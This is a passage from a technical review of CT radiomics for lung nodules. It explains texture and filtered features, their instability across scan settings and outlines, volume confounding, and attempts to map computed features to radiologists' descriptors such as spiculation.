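joint entropy = −Σ p(i, j) log₂ p(i, j)

Contrast weights each pair by the squared difference between its gray levels. Equal neighbors add nothing, so the contrast is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 in patch A and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in patch B. This matches what the eye sees, since the gray level changes at every step in the checkerboard of patch B but only once per row in patch A.

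Joint entropy ranks the patches the other way. Patch A has four kinds of pair and a joint entropy of about 1.92 bits, while patch B has two equally common kinds and a joint entropy of 1 bit. Joint entropy measures how unpredictable the pairs are, and a checkerboard is perfectly regular. Translating "higher entropy" as "more heterogeneous" in a report would therefore mean describing the two plain halves of patch A as more heterogeneous than the checkerboard.

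The feature's value also depends on the direction in which neighbors are compared. A flat image has four directions (horizontal, vertical and two diagonals), and a three-dimensional one has 13. Software can compute the feature for each direction and average the results, or merge the matrices and compute the feature once. Averaging over the four directions gives a joint entropy of 1.69 bits for patch A and 1.00 for patch B. Merging gives 1.79 and 1.99, which reverses the order. Patch B's entropy rises because diagonal neighbors in a checkerboard are always equal and horizontal and vertical ones never are, so the merged matrix contains all four kinds of pair in similar numbers.

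This reversal is an extreme case. On IBSI's lung cancer scan, averaging and merging in three dimensions give almost the same joint entropy, such as 6.39 and 6.42 bits under one set of processing choices. The other choices matter more, since the tumor's joint entropy ranges from 4.95 to 6.42 bits across the five sets in the IBSI manual. A published entropy value is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used to compute it.

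With 32 gray levels, the co-occurrence matrix has 1,024 cells, but a small nodule of 65 voxels has fewer than 65 pairs of neighboring voxels in any one direction. Most cells therefore stay empty, and a few voxels can noticeably change the texture features calculated from the matrix.

### Other texture families

The other families count different arrangements of gray levels. Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Manual of MEDiml*, describe five:

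- The run-length matrix counts unbroken lines of voxels with the same gray level, by level and length; horizontally, patch A has eight runs of two and patch B has sixteen runs of one.
- The size-zone matrix counts connected patches of one gray level, by level and size.
- The distance-zone matrix counts the same connected patches by level and by their distance from the nodule's edge.
- The neighborhood gray-tone difference matrix adds up how far voxels of each gray level differ from the average of their neighbors.
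- The neighboring gray-level dependence matrix counts how many of a voxel's neighbors have a similar gray level.

A pattern that is obvious in one family may not show up in another. If diagonal neighbors count as connected, as they usually do, patches A and B have the same size-zone matrix, because each has one zone of eight 1s and one of eight 2s.

### Filters and unreadable names

Researchers can also filter the image and then compute the features again. Along each of the three axes, a wavelet filter keeps either the slow changes in density (low-pass, L) or the rapid ones (high-pass, H). This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 new images, named LLL, LLH and so on up to HHH.

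Liu and colleagues computed 107 features from the original image, of which 14 were shape features, 18 first-order and 75 texture. Filtering does not alter the outline, so the shape features stay the same, but the other 93 can be recomputed on each of the eight wavelet images. This adds 744 features, for a total of 851.

A Laplacian-of-Gaussian filter smooths the image over a chosen width, then measures how much each point differs from its surroundings. Spots and edges of about that width stand out. Each width produces another image, so five widths would add 465 features to Liu and colleagues' 851. A second IBSI manual, *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), covers these filters.

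As the number of features increases, their names also get longer. One of the most influential features in a model by Liu and colleagues was "wavelet_LLH_glcm_MCC." To understand this name, a reader has to know that the software kept slow changes along two axes and rapid changes along the third, built a co-occurrence matrix from the result and computed its maximal correlation coefficient. Liu and colleagues interpret low values as a more complex texture and associate them with malignancy, but this is the texture of a filtered image that radiologists do not look at.

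Filtering also changes what features mean. The mean of a CT image is a density in Hounsfield units, but after high-pass filtering it becomes an average of rapid changes in intensity. Ait Lhaj Loutfi and colleagues therefore compute no simple intensity statistics on filtered images. They still extract 18,112 features per CT scan, partly because they also use texture features as filters. The software replaces each voxel with a GLCM feature of its surroundings, then computes the texture of the resulting map.

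They then tested whether the extra features help, using 2,104 scans of lung, brain and kidney tumors in five groups of patients. In each group, they chose the simplest set of features that no more complex set significantly outperformed. Shape was enough in two groups, intensity in two and texture in one. Filtered features were never chosen. This rule favors simple sets, so it could miss a small benefit, but the differences were small. For distinguishing adenocarcinomas from other cancers in 506 lung scans, intensity features had an AUC of 0.76 and the best sets with filtered features had 0.77. The test did not address whether a nodule is cancer at all.

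### Choosing features and a classifier

With 851 features and a few hundred cancers, some features will match the diagnoses by chance. Many also repeat one another. IBSI's list includes two versions of compactness, spherical disproportion and asphericity, all of which can be calculated directly from sphericity. Researchers therefore discard most features before or during training. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, distinguish three approaches:

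- Filter methods (unrelated to image filters) rank features by a statistic, such as their correlation with the diagnosis.
- Wrapper methods train the model on many different subsets and keep the best.
- Embedded methods discard features during training. The lasso, for example, penalizes large weights so that many shrink to exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues reduced 851 features to five in several steps. Using 705 nodules with at least four outlines each, they kept features whose values agreed well from one outline to another. They then shifted each outline onto neighboring tissue and dropped features that barely changed, because these were unlikely to describe the nodule. They kept only one of any two features with a correlation above 0.85. This left 113 features, from which another method picked five that were related to malignancy but not closely related to one another. Brocki and Chung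 used the lasso, which reduced 107 features to 13 without loss of accuracy.

Feature selection reduces the number of features in a model, but it can also make explanations arbitrary. If two features both track size, a small change in the training data may decide which one is kept, and therefore which explanation the doctor sees. Neha and Shukla warn that the selected features often vary substantially between samples of the same data. They also warn against selecting features on the full dataset before setting aside test patients. Data from the test patients then influences the selection, which makes the model look better than it is.

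The classifier turns the remaining features into a score. It may be a logistic regression, like the Brock model, or a more complex method such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Liu and colleagues tried six classifiers. With only shape and size features, logistic regression did about as well as a random forest on the validation nodules, so they chose it because it is simpler. The table gives the test results for their best model with each set of features. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

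| Features available | Features used | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and size only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All 851 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| All except shape and size | 20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The best model's three features were the length of the second-longest axis, sphericity and elongation. It gave higher scores to larger, less round and more elongated nodules. This is encouraging for readable models, but the evidence is limited. The test set had only about 35 nodules labeled malignant, so the top two models differ in sensitivity by less than one nodule. The article also gives conflicting AUCs, including both 0.53 and 0.82 for the model without shape and size.

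More importantly, Liu and colleagues based their labels on radiologists' ratings rather than diagnoses, calling a nodule malignant if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. They suggest that shape and size worked well because radiologists rely on these features when rating. The experiment therefore shows that three features can largely reproduce radiologists' opinions. Texture might still help to identify cancers that radiologists misjudge.

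### Which features a clinician can picture

Neha and Shukla rate first-order and shape features as highly interpretable, texture features as moderately so and features of filtered images as poorly so. This is a useful starting point, but the first-order and shape groups each contain easy and difficult features. A finer ranking, from easiest to hardest to picture, might look like this:

| Rank | Features | What a clinician can picture |
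|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volume, diameter, axis lengths | The size of the nodule, as measured on the scan |
| 2 | Mean and median intensity | Its typical density in Hounsfield units |
| 3 | Sphericity, elongation | Its overall form, though sphericity has several possible causes |
| 4 | First-order entropy, energy | Little without knowing the bins and other settings |
| 5 | Texture of the original image | Sometimes a pattern, as with contrast, but often not |
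| 6 | Any feature of a filtered image | Almost nothing, because the filtered image is not on the screen |

Energy is the sum of the squared densities of a nodule's voxels, so it grows with the size of the nodule. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a ground-glass voxel at −700 HU contributes 490,000 and a soft-tissue voxel at 40 HU only 1,600. A ground-glass nodule would therefore have far more energy than a solid nodule of the same size. PyRadiomics has a setting that adds a constant, such as 2,000, to every density before squaring. The ground-glass voxel then contributes 1.69 million and the soft-tissue voxel 4.16 million, so the solid nodule has more energy.

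Brocki and Chung likewise say that radiomic features are interpretable because they follow from fairly simple mathematical definitions, but that many may not be intuitive for clinicians. A clear formula lets another laboratory recompute the value and find mistakes. For a radiologist, a more useful test is whether someone looking at two nodules could tell which has the higher value. Volume passes this test easily, and mean density usually does. Joint entropy fails it even on patches of 16 squares, where the answer depends on how the software combines directions.

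## When a feature changes though the nodule has not

A feature that a clinician can picture is still a poor basis for an explanation if its value depends on how the hospital made the scan. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.5 to the log-odds of cancer for each standard deviation by which a nodule's texture contrast exceeds the average. On thin slices, the nodule's contrast is one standard deviation above the average, which multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.65, and the explanation lists uneven texture as a reason for concern. Thicker slices from the same scan blur the nodule and lower its contrast to one standard deviation below the average. This multiplies the odds by about 0.61, and the explanation lists texture as reassuring. Both explanations describe the model correctly, but they differ because slice thickness changed the feature's value, which is a separate problem from instability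 in the explanation method.

A model can have good accuracy even if its features change when the nodule has not. In *Impact of CT acquisition settings on the stability of radiomic features*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,376 nodules, using 20 features that an algorithm selected from 1,394. The model had an AUC of 0.86 in cross-validation. They then tested it on ten versions of the scans of 48 other nodules, half of them malignant. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76, but in nine of the ten versions the model flagged fewer than 11% of the cancers. It still ranked malignant nodules above benign ones to some extent, but almost all its scores had dropped below the threshold. Only one of the 20 features met the researchers' criterion for stability.

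### Measuring stability

*Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features* (Jha, Mithun and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A feature is repeatable if its value stays the same when someone scans the same patient again in the same way, and reproducible if it stays the same when the scanner, settings, software or operator changes.

Researchers usually report both with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of a feature's total variance that comes from real differences between nodules:

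ICC = variance between nodules / (variance between nodules + variance between settings + remaining error)

If the variance between nodules is 9 and the variance from measurement error is 1, the ICC is 0.9. In a group of more similar nodules, with a variance of 1.5, the same measurement error gives an ICC of 0.6. The cut-off for a stable feature also varies, from 0.75 to 0.9 in the studies below, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Some studies instead use the concordance correlation coefficient, which is also 1 for perfect agreement.

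The standard dataset for testing repeatability in lung cancer is RIDER, a public collection of paired scans from 31 patients, with each pair taken within 15 minutes on the same scanner. Jha and colleagues found that 82% of 1,080 features had an intraclass correlation coefficient of at least 0.9 on RIDER. They also scanned a phantom, an artificial test object, on three scanners, and only 14% of features reached that level across scanners. Part of the gap comes from the phantom, since only 45% of its features were repeatable even on the same scanner. The scanner can still have a large effect. *Quantitative radiomics studies for tissue characterization*, a review of radiomics methods, describes a phantom experiment in which texture varied about as much between scanners as between patients with lung cancer.

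### The drawn outline

In *The impact of Inter-observation variation on radiomic features of pulmonary nodules* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), six doctors and a neural network outlined the same 232 nodules, whose median diameter was 5.6 mm. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The other doctors' outlines had a median overlap of 0.66 to 0.80 with those of the most experienced radiologist.

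Despite these differences, 86% of 1,246 features had a concordance of at least 0.75. Median concordance was 0.93 for solid nodules and 0.85 for ground-glass nodules, whose hazy borders are harder to trace. Fewer wavelet features (83%) than Laplacian-of-Gaussian features (92%) reached the 0.75 cut-off.

Shape features had no advantage here, at 79%, because software computes them from the outline alone. They tend to look better in studies of scanner settings, partly because researchers often draw one outline and copy it to every version of the scan. Zhou and colleagues did this, so their experiment could not show how a change of setting might affect where someone draws the border.

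### Slice thickness and reconstruction kernel

A thick CT slice can average different tissues within one voxel. If a 5 mm slice contains 2 mm of solid nodule at 40 HU and 3 mm of lung at −800 HU, the voxel has a density of −464 HU, which looks like ground glass. This partial volume effect alters densities at the nodule's edge and blurs the texture inside.

The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the scanner's computer applies while building the image. A sharp kernel preserves fine edges along with noise, and a smooth one suppresses both. The choice of kernel affects texture and wavelet features most because they respond to small changes in density over short distances.

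Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same scans for 1,227 nodules with an average diameter of 9 mm:

| What differed between versions | Features with an ICC of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Slice thickness (1, 3 or 5 mm) | 7.0% |
| Image matrix (512 or 1,024 pixels across) | 31.8% |
| Reconstruction kernel (six types) | 35.9% |
| Export from the scanner or from the hospital's image archive | 83.0% |
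| Stable in all four comparisons | 5.2% |

Jha and colleagues found a milder effect of slice thickness, with 47% of features reaching an ICC of 0.9 between 2 mm and 5 mm slices. Their patients had diagnosed lung cancers, which were probably larger than most of Zhou's nodules. Shape was the most reproducible feature family in *Impact of slice thickness on reproducibility of CT radiomic features*, but only 57% of shape features were reproducible.

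No slice thickness is best for every feature. In *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible*, Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2020) made 320 versions of the scans of 23 nodules by varying dose, kernel and slice thickness. Volume measurements became less consistent when slices were thicker than 2 mm, whereas texture features agreed better between settings when slices were thick. Thick slices average away noise, but they also remove some of the detail that texture features should measure. Overall, co-occurrence features were the family most affected by changes in these settings.

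The reconstruction kernel also affects features when slice thickness stays the same. Zhao (2021), in *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics*, describes a repeat-scan experiment in which 89 features generally agreed when both scans had the same settings. But texture features agreed poorly between sharp and smooth kernels, and the researchers concluded that the two kernel types should not be treated as interchangeable.

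### Radiation dose and breathing

A lower dose makes the image noisier. Noise largely cancels out in an average over many voxels, but it increases the differences between neighboring voxels, which texture features measure.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility*, scanned 94 patients twice within seconds, the second time at about a sixth of the dose. With traditional reconstruction, noise rose from 26 to 42 HU. Mean concordance between the doses was 0.98 for intensity and shape features and 0.90 for texture, while wavelet features were below 0.75.

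In *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters*, a phantom study, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that dose significantly changed 18 of 20 density and texture features in artificial solid nodules, and the reconstruction kernel changed 19. Such significant differences are compatible with high agreement among patients' nodules, because repeated scans of an unchanging object can reveal very small shifts.

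Newer reconstruction software can reduce the effect of dose on feature values, but it can also change the values itself. In the study of 94 patients, strong deep learning reconstruction raised the concordance of texture values between doses to 0.91, but those values had a concordance of only 0.88 with the ones from traditional reconstruction of the same low-dose scan. A hospital that upgrades its software may therefore change its patients' feature values.

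Breathing moves a nodule and can distort its shape and density on the scan. Patients usually hold their breath for a diagnostic scan, but not always at the same depth. *Radiomic feature stability across 4D respiratory phases* (Du, Baine and colleagues, 2019) measured 841 features in 20 lung cancer patients at eight points in the breathing cycle. For 26% of features, the standard deviation across the cycle averaged more than 20% of the mean. This average was at most 10% for every shape feature, while neighborhood gray-tone difference features were the least stable. Features did not clearly vary more in tumors that moved farther, so some of the variation may have come from image noise.

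### Bin width

Bin width affects the features even when the scan is identical. Two neighboring voxels that differ by 100 HU are four bins apart if each bin is 25 HU wide, and two bins apart if each is 50 HU wide. Co-occurrence contrast squares this distance, so the pair counts as 16 in the first case and 4 in the second. Halving the bin width can also raise first-order entropy by up to 1 bit, because voxels that shared a bin may now fall into two.

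Changing the intensity bins alters texture features and first-order entropy, but not shape or mean density. Binning is one of the choices that make joint entropy values vary widely on IBSI's lung cancer scan. It is also the easiest source of change to remove, since anyone with the original scan and outline can recompute the features with the intended bins.

### Why small nodules are the hard case

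A 6 mm sphere has a volume of π × 6³ / 6 = 113 mm³, so it holds about 113 voxels at 1 mm spacing. Removing an outer layer one voxel thick leaves a 4 mm sphere with about 34 voxels. The other 79, or 70%, lie on the edge, where a voxel can contain both nodule and lung.

| Diameter | Voxels at 1 mm spacing | Share on the edge | Volume lost if the outline is 0.5 mm too tight all around |
|---|---|---|---|
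| 6 mm | 113 | 70% | 42% |
| 10 mm | 524 | 49% | 27% |
| 20 mm | 4,189 | 27% | 14% |
| 30 mm | 14,137 | 19% | 10% |

The half-millimeter error in the table gives a Dice coefficient of 0.73 for the 6 mm nodule and 0.92 for the 20 mm one. The doctors who outlined 232 mostly small nodules may therefore have disagreed by only about half a voxel.

Measurements on patients show the same pattern. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues reconstructed each low-dose scan in different ways, feature values varied by an average of 14.2% in nodules under 10 mm, 8.5% in those of 10 to 20 mm and 5.2% in those of 20 to 30 mm. If a small nodule's follow-up scan uses different settings, a change in texture may therefore come from those settings rather than the nodule.

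### Texture features that measure size

Some features are stable because they mostly measure size, which is stable. Gray-level non-uniformity, from the run-length matrix, is an example. The software counts the runs at each gray level, squares each count, adds the squares and divides by the total number of runs. If a nodule doubles in size with the same pattern, every count doubles, so the sum of squares quadruples and the total number of runs doubles. The feature then doubles, although the texture is the same.

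Jha and colleagues found that tumor volume was the most stable feature, with a median ICC of 0.99. About 21% of the features that were stable in all their experiments correlated very strongly with volume, compared with 7% of all features. Selecting features for stability can therefore favor proxies for tumor size. The problem may be more widespread in other data, since *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects* reports strong correlations with tumor volume for nearly 30% of features.

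In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019) examined a four-feature radiomic signature for predicting survival in lung and head-and-neck cancer. Its concordance index, the probability of ranking two patients' survival correctly, was 0.64 on external data. They then shuffled the voxels at random, which destroys the texture but leaves the outline intact. Features from the shuffled images gave an index of 0.64 for head-and-neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumor volume alone gave 0.64, and three of the four features correlated strongly with volume. They concluded that the signature was a surrogate for volume and that intensity and texture did not matter for its predictions.

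Welch and colleagues recommend testing whether a radiomic model adds anything to accepted clinical factors, checking its features for hidden dependence on one another, and using open-source software so that others can repeat the work. The shuffling experiment is also a useful check on any model that supposedly relies on texture.

Their signature predicted survival, so the result does not show that nodule classifiers have the same fault. Size is also a sign of malignancy, so a model may predict well using a feature that stands in for size. The explanation would still mislead, because a doctor who reads that a nodule is both large and "heterogeneous" may count two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

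### Remedies

Before training, stability filtering removes features that vary too much when the nodule has not changed. Zhou and colleagues built a second model from the 73 features that were stable in all their comparisons. Its AUC in cross-validation was slightly lower, at 0.83, but its sensitivity stayed between 49% and 63% across the ten versions of the test scans. The original model had a slightly higher AUC in eight of the ten, so filtering mainly kept the scores on a consistent scale. The researchers had also used the test nodules to identify the stable features, which may make the result look better than it should.

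Selecting features for reproducibility protects only against the changes that researchers test. In *Low-Dose CT-Based Radiomic Model to Identify Malignant Lung Nodules*, Liu, Corti and colleagues (2024) kept features with an ICC above 0.75 across four radiologists' outlines. According to SHAP, the three most influential features in their model were the nodule's longest axis, its sphericity and a wavelet texture feature. Comparing outlines does not show whether the wavelet feature would remain stable under a different reconstruction kernel.

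A list of features that are stable in one set of scans does not necessarily apply to another. *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis* compared the RIDER lung scans with repeat scans of 40 patients with rectal cancer. Zhao reports that 446 of 542 features were stable in the lung scans but only 9 in the rectal scans, which had thicker slices and were taken days apart.

**Harmonization** adjusts feature values after extraction. ComBat, a widely used method, estimates how each scanner shifts a feature's average and changes its spread, then removes both effects. Suppose contrast has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 on scanner A, and an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5 on scanner B. A nodule with a contrast of 40 on scanner A is one standard deviation above average, so its value on scanner B's scale is 25. The full method can also account for known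 differences between patient groups, so that it does not remove differences caused by a higher cancer rate at one hospital.

ComBat needs enough patients from each scanner to estimate these effects, and it cannot restore detail lost in thick slices. Neha and Shukla also warn that harmonization introduces modeling assumptions, which researchers need to report. Another drawback for doctors is that the adjusted value no longer matches what anyone would measure on the scan.

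Standard protocols prevent differences in scan settings. Erdal and colleagues advise keeping slice thickness the same between a patient's scans and, if a change is unavoidable, changing only one setting. Such protocols do not help with existing scans. Chen, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Radiomics in Pulmonary Nodule Management*, still describe the lack of worldwide imaging standards as a significant constraint.

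Quality checklists show readers what researchers tested, but they do not make features more stable. The radiomics quality score, introduced in 2017, awards up to 36 points for practices such as documenting the scan protocol and sharing data. Zhao reports that published studies averaged fewer than 10 points.

Only about 20% to 40% of the lung cancer CT radiomics studies in Zhao's review, which covered work up to July 2020, tested features on repeat scans or repeat outlines. The share reporting both slice thickness and kernel rose from 10% in 2016 to 50% in 2020. These figures cover lung cancer in general and do not include harmonization, so they give only a rough idea of practice in recent nodule studies.

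## Translating computed features into radiologists' terms

Even a stable feature explains little if the reader does not know what it measures. "GLCM joint entropy" has an exact formula, but radiologists do not use the term in their reports. A doctor who learns that a joint entropy of 6.4 bits raised a nodule's score needs to know what that looks like on the scan, for example uneven density or a solid portion within a hazy area. Researchers have tried asking experts to match existing features to clinical signs, designing new features for particular signs, and checking which features correlate with radiologists' ratings.

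*Mapping LIDC, radLex®, and lung nodule image features* (2011) was an early attempt to connect the LIDC ratings to image features and to RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology. *Radiomics of Lung Nodules* describes work on a shared scheme that sorts features into size, shape, margin, intensity and texture. From such a scheme, a reader can learn what kind of quantity a feature is, but not which clinical sign it matches.

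### A dictionary for Lung-RADS

In *Towards Interpretable AI in Personalized Medicine*, Jouzdani, Taeb and colleagues (2025) propose a dictionary that links radiomic features to ten descriptors from Lung-RADS, including attenuation (density), margin irregularity and spiculation. They searched the literature for features that could stand in for each descriptor, and eight expert reviewers checked the result.

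Jouzdani and colleagues then tested the dictionary on 977 patients from 12 public collections, computing 110 PyRadiomics features for each manually outlined nodule. Only 499 cases had labels, so they used semi-supervised learning, which also draws on unlabeled cases. They compared seven ways of selecting features and ten classifiers. The best combination ranked features by how much their averages differed between classes, then used a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates the classes. Its mean accuracy in validation was 0.79. According to SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, the influential features included some that the dictionary links to attenuation, margin irregularity and spiculation. They take this as support for the mapping.

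The accuracy is weak evidence for the translation, because the classifier uses the features' values, not their clinical names. Swapping "spiculation" and "attenuation" in the dictionary would leave the accuracy at 0.79. The SHAP result is slightly better evidence, since we would expect at least some of the features linked to known warning signs to matter. But a feature that mostly tracks size could also be influential, whatever clinical term the dictionary gives it.

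Jouzdani and colleagues cite the literature, the eight reviewers and the SHAP analysis as support for the mapping, so it depends on expert judgment. A direct test would compare each feature with radiologists' ratings of the same nodules.

### What the entries look like

Some of the same researchers made a similar dictionary for breast MRI, which shows how such entries work and how they can go wrong. *Radiological and Biological Dictionary of Radiomics Features* (Gorji, Sanati and colleagues, 2025) links 56 features to terms from BI-RADS, the breast counterpart of Lung-RADS. Each entry gives a descriptor, the BI-RADS categories that usually go with it (4 and 5 are the suspicious ones) and the meaning of a high value. In the four breast entries below, "enhancement" means the brightening of tissue after an injection of contrast agent.

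| Feature | Descriptor | BI-RADS | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphericity | Round or oval shape | 2–3 | "Closer to perfect sphere" |
| Surface-to-volume ratio | Irregular shape | 4–5 | "More complex or irregular surface" |
| Joint entropy (GLCM) | Heterogeneous enhancement | 4–5 | "Gray-level combinations are more diverse" |
| Gray-level non-uniformity (dependence matrix) | Heterogeneous enhancement | 4–5 | "Some intensities occur more than others" |

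The entry for sphericity is sound. The entry for surface-to-volume ratio holds only when comparing lesions of equal volume, because the ratio also depends on size.

The dictionary's last entry reverses the feature's meaning by treating high values as a sign of heterogeneity. Like its run-length counterpart, this feature is the sum of squared counts divided by the total count, but it counts the voxels at each gray level. A uniform lesion of 1,000 voxels, all at one gray level, has a value of 1,000. If the voxels are spread evenly over ten levels, the value falls to 100.

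The mistake may have misled Gorji and colleagues when they used the dictionary to interpret a model that distinguishes triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type, from other breast cancers. High gray-level non-uniformity pushed predictions toward triple-negative, whereas earlier studies associate heterogeneous enhancement with the other types. The researchers attributed such conflicts to the model's imperfect performance and an unsettled literature. A simpler explanation is that the feature is higher in uniform tumors and in large ones. Three medical physicists, three doctors, a radiologist and a biologist had reviewed this dictionary too.

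For 52 features without an expert entry, Gorji and colleagues inferred a meaning from the model. Radiologists often describe triple-negative tumors as round and smooth with a bright rim, and the other types as irregular, spiculated and heterogeneous. Each feature received all three descriptions of whichever group its high values pushed predictions toward. As a result, the length of the tumor's longest axis was labeled "round" and "smooth," while its maximum diameter in a slice was labeled "irregular" and "spiculated," although both measure how long the tumor is.

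This method supplied most of the translations for the 30 most important features in the three best models, because only seven of those features had an expert entry. The best model's accuracy fell from 0.83 in validation to 0.67 on external data, so the inferred meanings may not hold for other patients.

Researchers who use someone else's dictionary run into similar problems. Testa, Brutti and Ferraro Petrillo (2026), in *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, used a related dictionary for thyroid ultrasound and could link only three of their model's top ten features to a clinical descriptor. They matched one of the three, elongation, to "taller-than-wide," a warning sign in thyroid nodules. But elongation doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, so a tall nodule and a wide one with the same proportions have the same value.

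### Measuring spikes directly

Another approach is to start from the clinical sign and design a feature to measure it. Choi, Nadeem and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Spiculation Quantification for Lung Cancer Screening*, did this for spiculation. Their software first covers the nodule with a mesh of triangles, then finds the spikes in three steps:

1. It maps the mesh onto a sphere in a way that preserves angles. The tip of a spike shrinks in the process, much as Africa looks too small next to Greenland on a map that preserves angles.
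2. At each point of the mesh, it computes the area distortion, ε = log(area on the sphere / area on the nodule), after scaling the two surfaces to the same total area. A patch that shrinks to a quarter of its area has an ε of −1.39.
3. It starts from the closed curves where ε is 0 and follows them toward the most negative point, the tip of the spike. The distances between the centers of successive curves add up to the spike's height.

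The spiculation score averages the sharpness of the spikes, giving more weight to tall ones:

score = Σ (mean ε of the spike × its height) / Σ heights

If a nodule has a 4 mm spike with a mean ε of −1.5 and a 2 mm spike with a mean ε of −0.6, the score is (−6.0 − 1.2) / 6 = −1.2. More negative scores mean sharper spikes. Ten identical spikes give the same score as one, so the researchers also count the spikes.

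They first tested the software on artificial nodules with spikes of known height. It found three of the four 2 mm spikes and all four 5 mm spikes, but overestimated their heights, at 3.8 and 6.5 mm on average. They then compared its results with radiologists' spiculation ratings for 883 LIDC-IDRI nodules, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order, −1 when they are in opposite orders, and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the ratings was −0.33 for the spiculation score alone and 0.48 for a combination of the spike measures.

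As a single feature, roundness matched the ratings better than the spiculation score did, with a correlation of −0.42. But the purpose-built spiculation score is easier to check, because a radiologist can look for a reported spike on the scan, whereas a nodule can also lack roundness because it is elongated or lobulated. Part of the mismatch between the score and the ratings may come from the hand-drawn outlines in LIDC-IDRI, which Choi and colleagues note do not trace spicules precisely.

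The benefit for diagnosis is uncertain. In 72 patients with a known diagnosis, adding the spike measures to a model with one shape and one texture feature raised its AUC from 0.89 to 0.92 in cross-validation. Adding the radiologists' spiculation ratings instead gave 0.91. Among the other 811 nodules, where the researchers had to use radiologists' suspicion of malignancy as the label, the AUC was 0.81 with or without the spike measures. When only the highest suspicion rating counted as malignant, adding the spike measures raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82.

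*CIRDataset* (Choi, Dahiya and Nadeem, 2022) used the same area distortion to mark spikes on 956 nodules, 883 from LIDC-IDRI and 73 from another public collection, LUNGx. The software classed sharp spikes as spiculation and rounded ones as lobulation, and an expert checked and corrected the marks. Other researchers can use the dataset to test whether a model said to respond to spiculation does so where spikes exist. However, the marks are not an independent check on the algorithm, because it produced them before the expert corrected them.

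The dataset comes with a neural network that outlines the nodule, marks its spikes and predicts malignancy. Most outlining networks smooth spikes away, so the researchers chose one that deforms a spherical mesh until it fits the nodule. On the 72 diagnosed LIDC-IDRI nodules, the network's marks overlapped with the dataset's by 0.55 for spiculation and 0.51 for lobulation (shared area divided by combined area). The network tended to mark scattered pockets instead of whole spikes.

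In the external test on LUNGx, the version that used only the mesh had an AUC of 0.73. LUNGx matches benign and malignant nodules by size, so the result suggests that the surface carries information beyond size, but it does not show that spikes were responsible. The part of the network that predicts malignancy receives 96 learned numbers for each of 1,000 mesh points, rather than a count or height of spikes. A doctor who sees marked spikes next to the score therefore cannot tell how much they contributed to it.

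### Correlating features with ratings

Yip, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested translations against radiologists' ratings, a step missing from the dictionaries. In *Associations between radiologist-defined semantic and automatically computed radiomic features*, they compared 57 computed features with nine attributes that radiologists had rated in 258 patients with lung adenocarcinoma. Six of the attributes had graded scales, and the table shows the strongest correlation for each, ignoring the sign.

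| Rated attribute | Most closely associated feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Texture (ground-glass, part-solid or solid) | Median intensity | 0.65 |
| Contour | Sphericity | 0.57 |
| Border definition | Sphericity | 0.42 |
| Lobulation | Tumor volume | 0.38 |
| Spiculation | Minimum of a wavelet-filtered image | 0.25 |
| Concavity | Sphericity | 0.23 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. That share is 42% for median intensity and texture, but only 6% for spiculation and the feature that best matches it, so labeling any of these 57 features "spiculation" would be mostly wrong.

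A correlation also does not establish what a feature measures. Volume was the best match for lobulation, perhaps because bulges are easier to see on a large tumor, but volume does not measure bulges. The results may differ for undiagnosed nodules, since every patient had cancer and only six of the 258 tumors were pure ground glass.

Yip and colleagues suggest that computed features correlate weakly with radiologists' ratings partly because radiologists use coarse scales and can miss subtle differences. They think the two may provide complementary information. If so, some features that help a model may have no equivalent in radiologists' terms, and assigning them one anyway would make the explanation less accurate.

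### How far radiologists agree

Radiologists' ratings are an imperfect standard because radiologists disagree with one another. Studies usually report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two radiologists agree on 80% of nodules and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

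The LIDC-IDRI ratings also have known faults. According to *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics and 3D CNNs* (2020), the spiculation and lobulation ratings are inconsistent in a subset of 100 of the first 399 cases released. *DICOM re‐encoding of volumetrically annotated Lung Imaging Database Consortium (LIDC) nodules* points out that the data files contain only the scores and a separate document explains what they mean, so researchers can accidentally reverse a scale. Reversing the spiculation scale would label the smoothest nodules as the most spiculated and could make a good feature look useless.

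Readings of other scans show how much agreement varies:

| Attribute | *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* | *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules | In patients with a previous cancer | Solid, under 1 cm |
| Spiculation | κ = 0.51 | κ of at least 0.80 |
| Lobulation | κ = 0.27 | κ = 0.77 |

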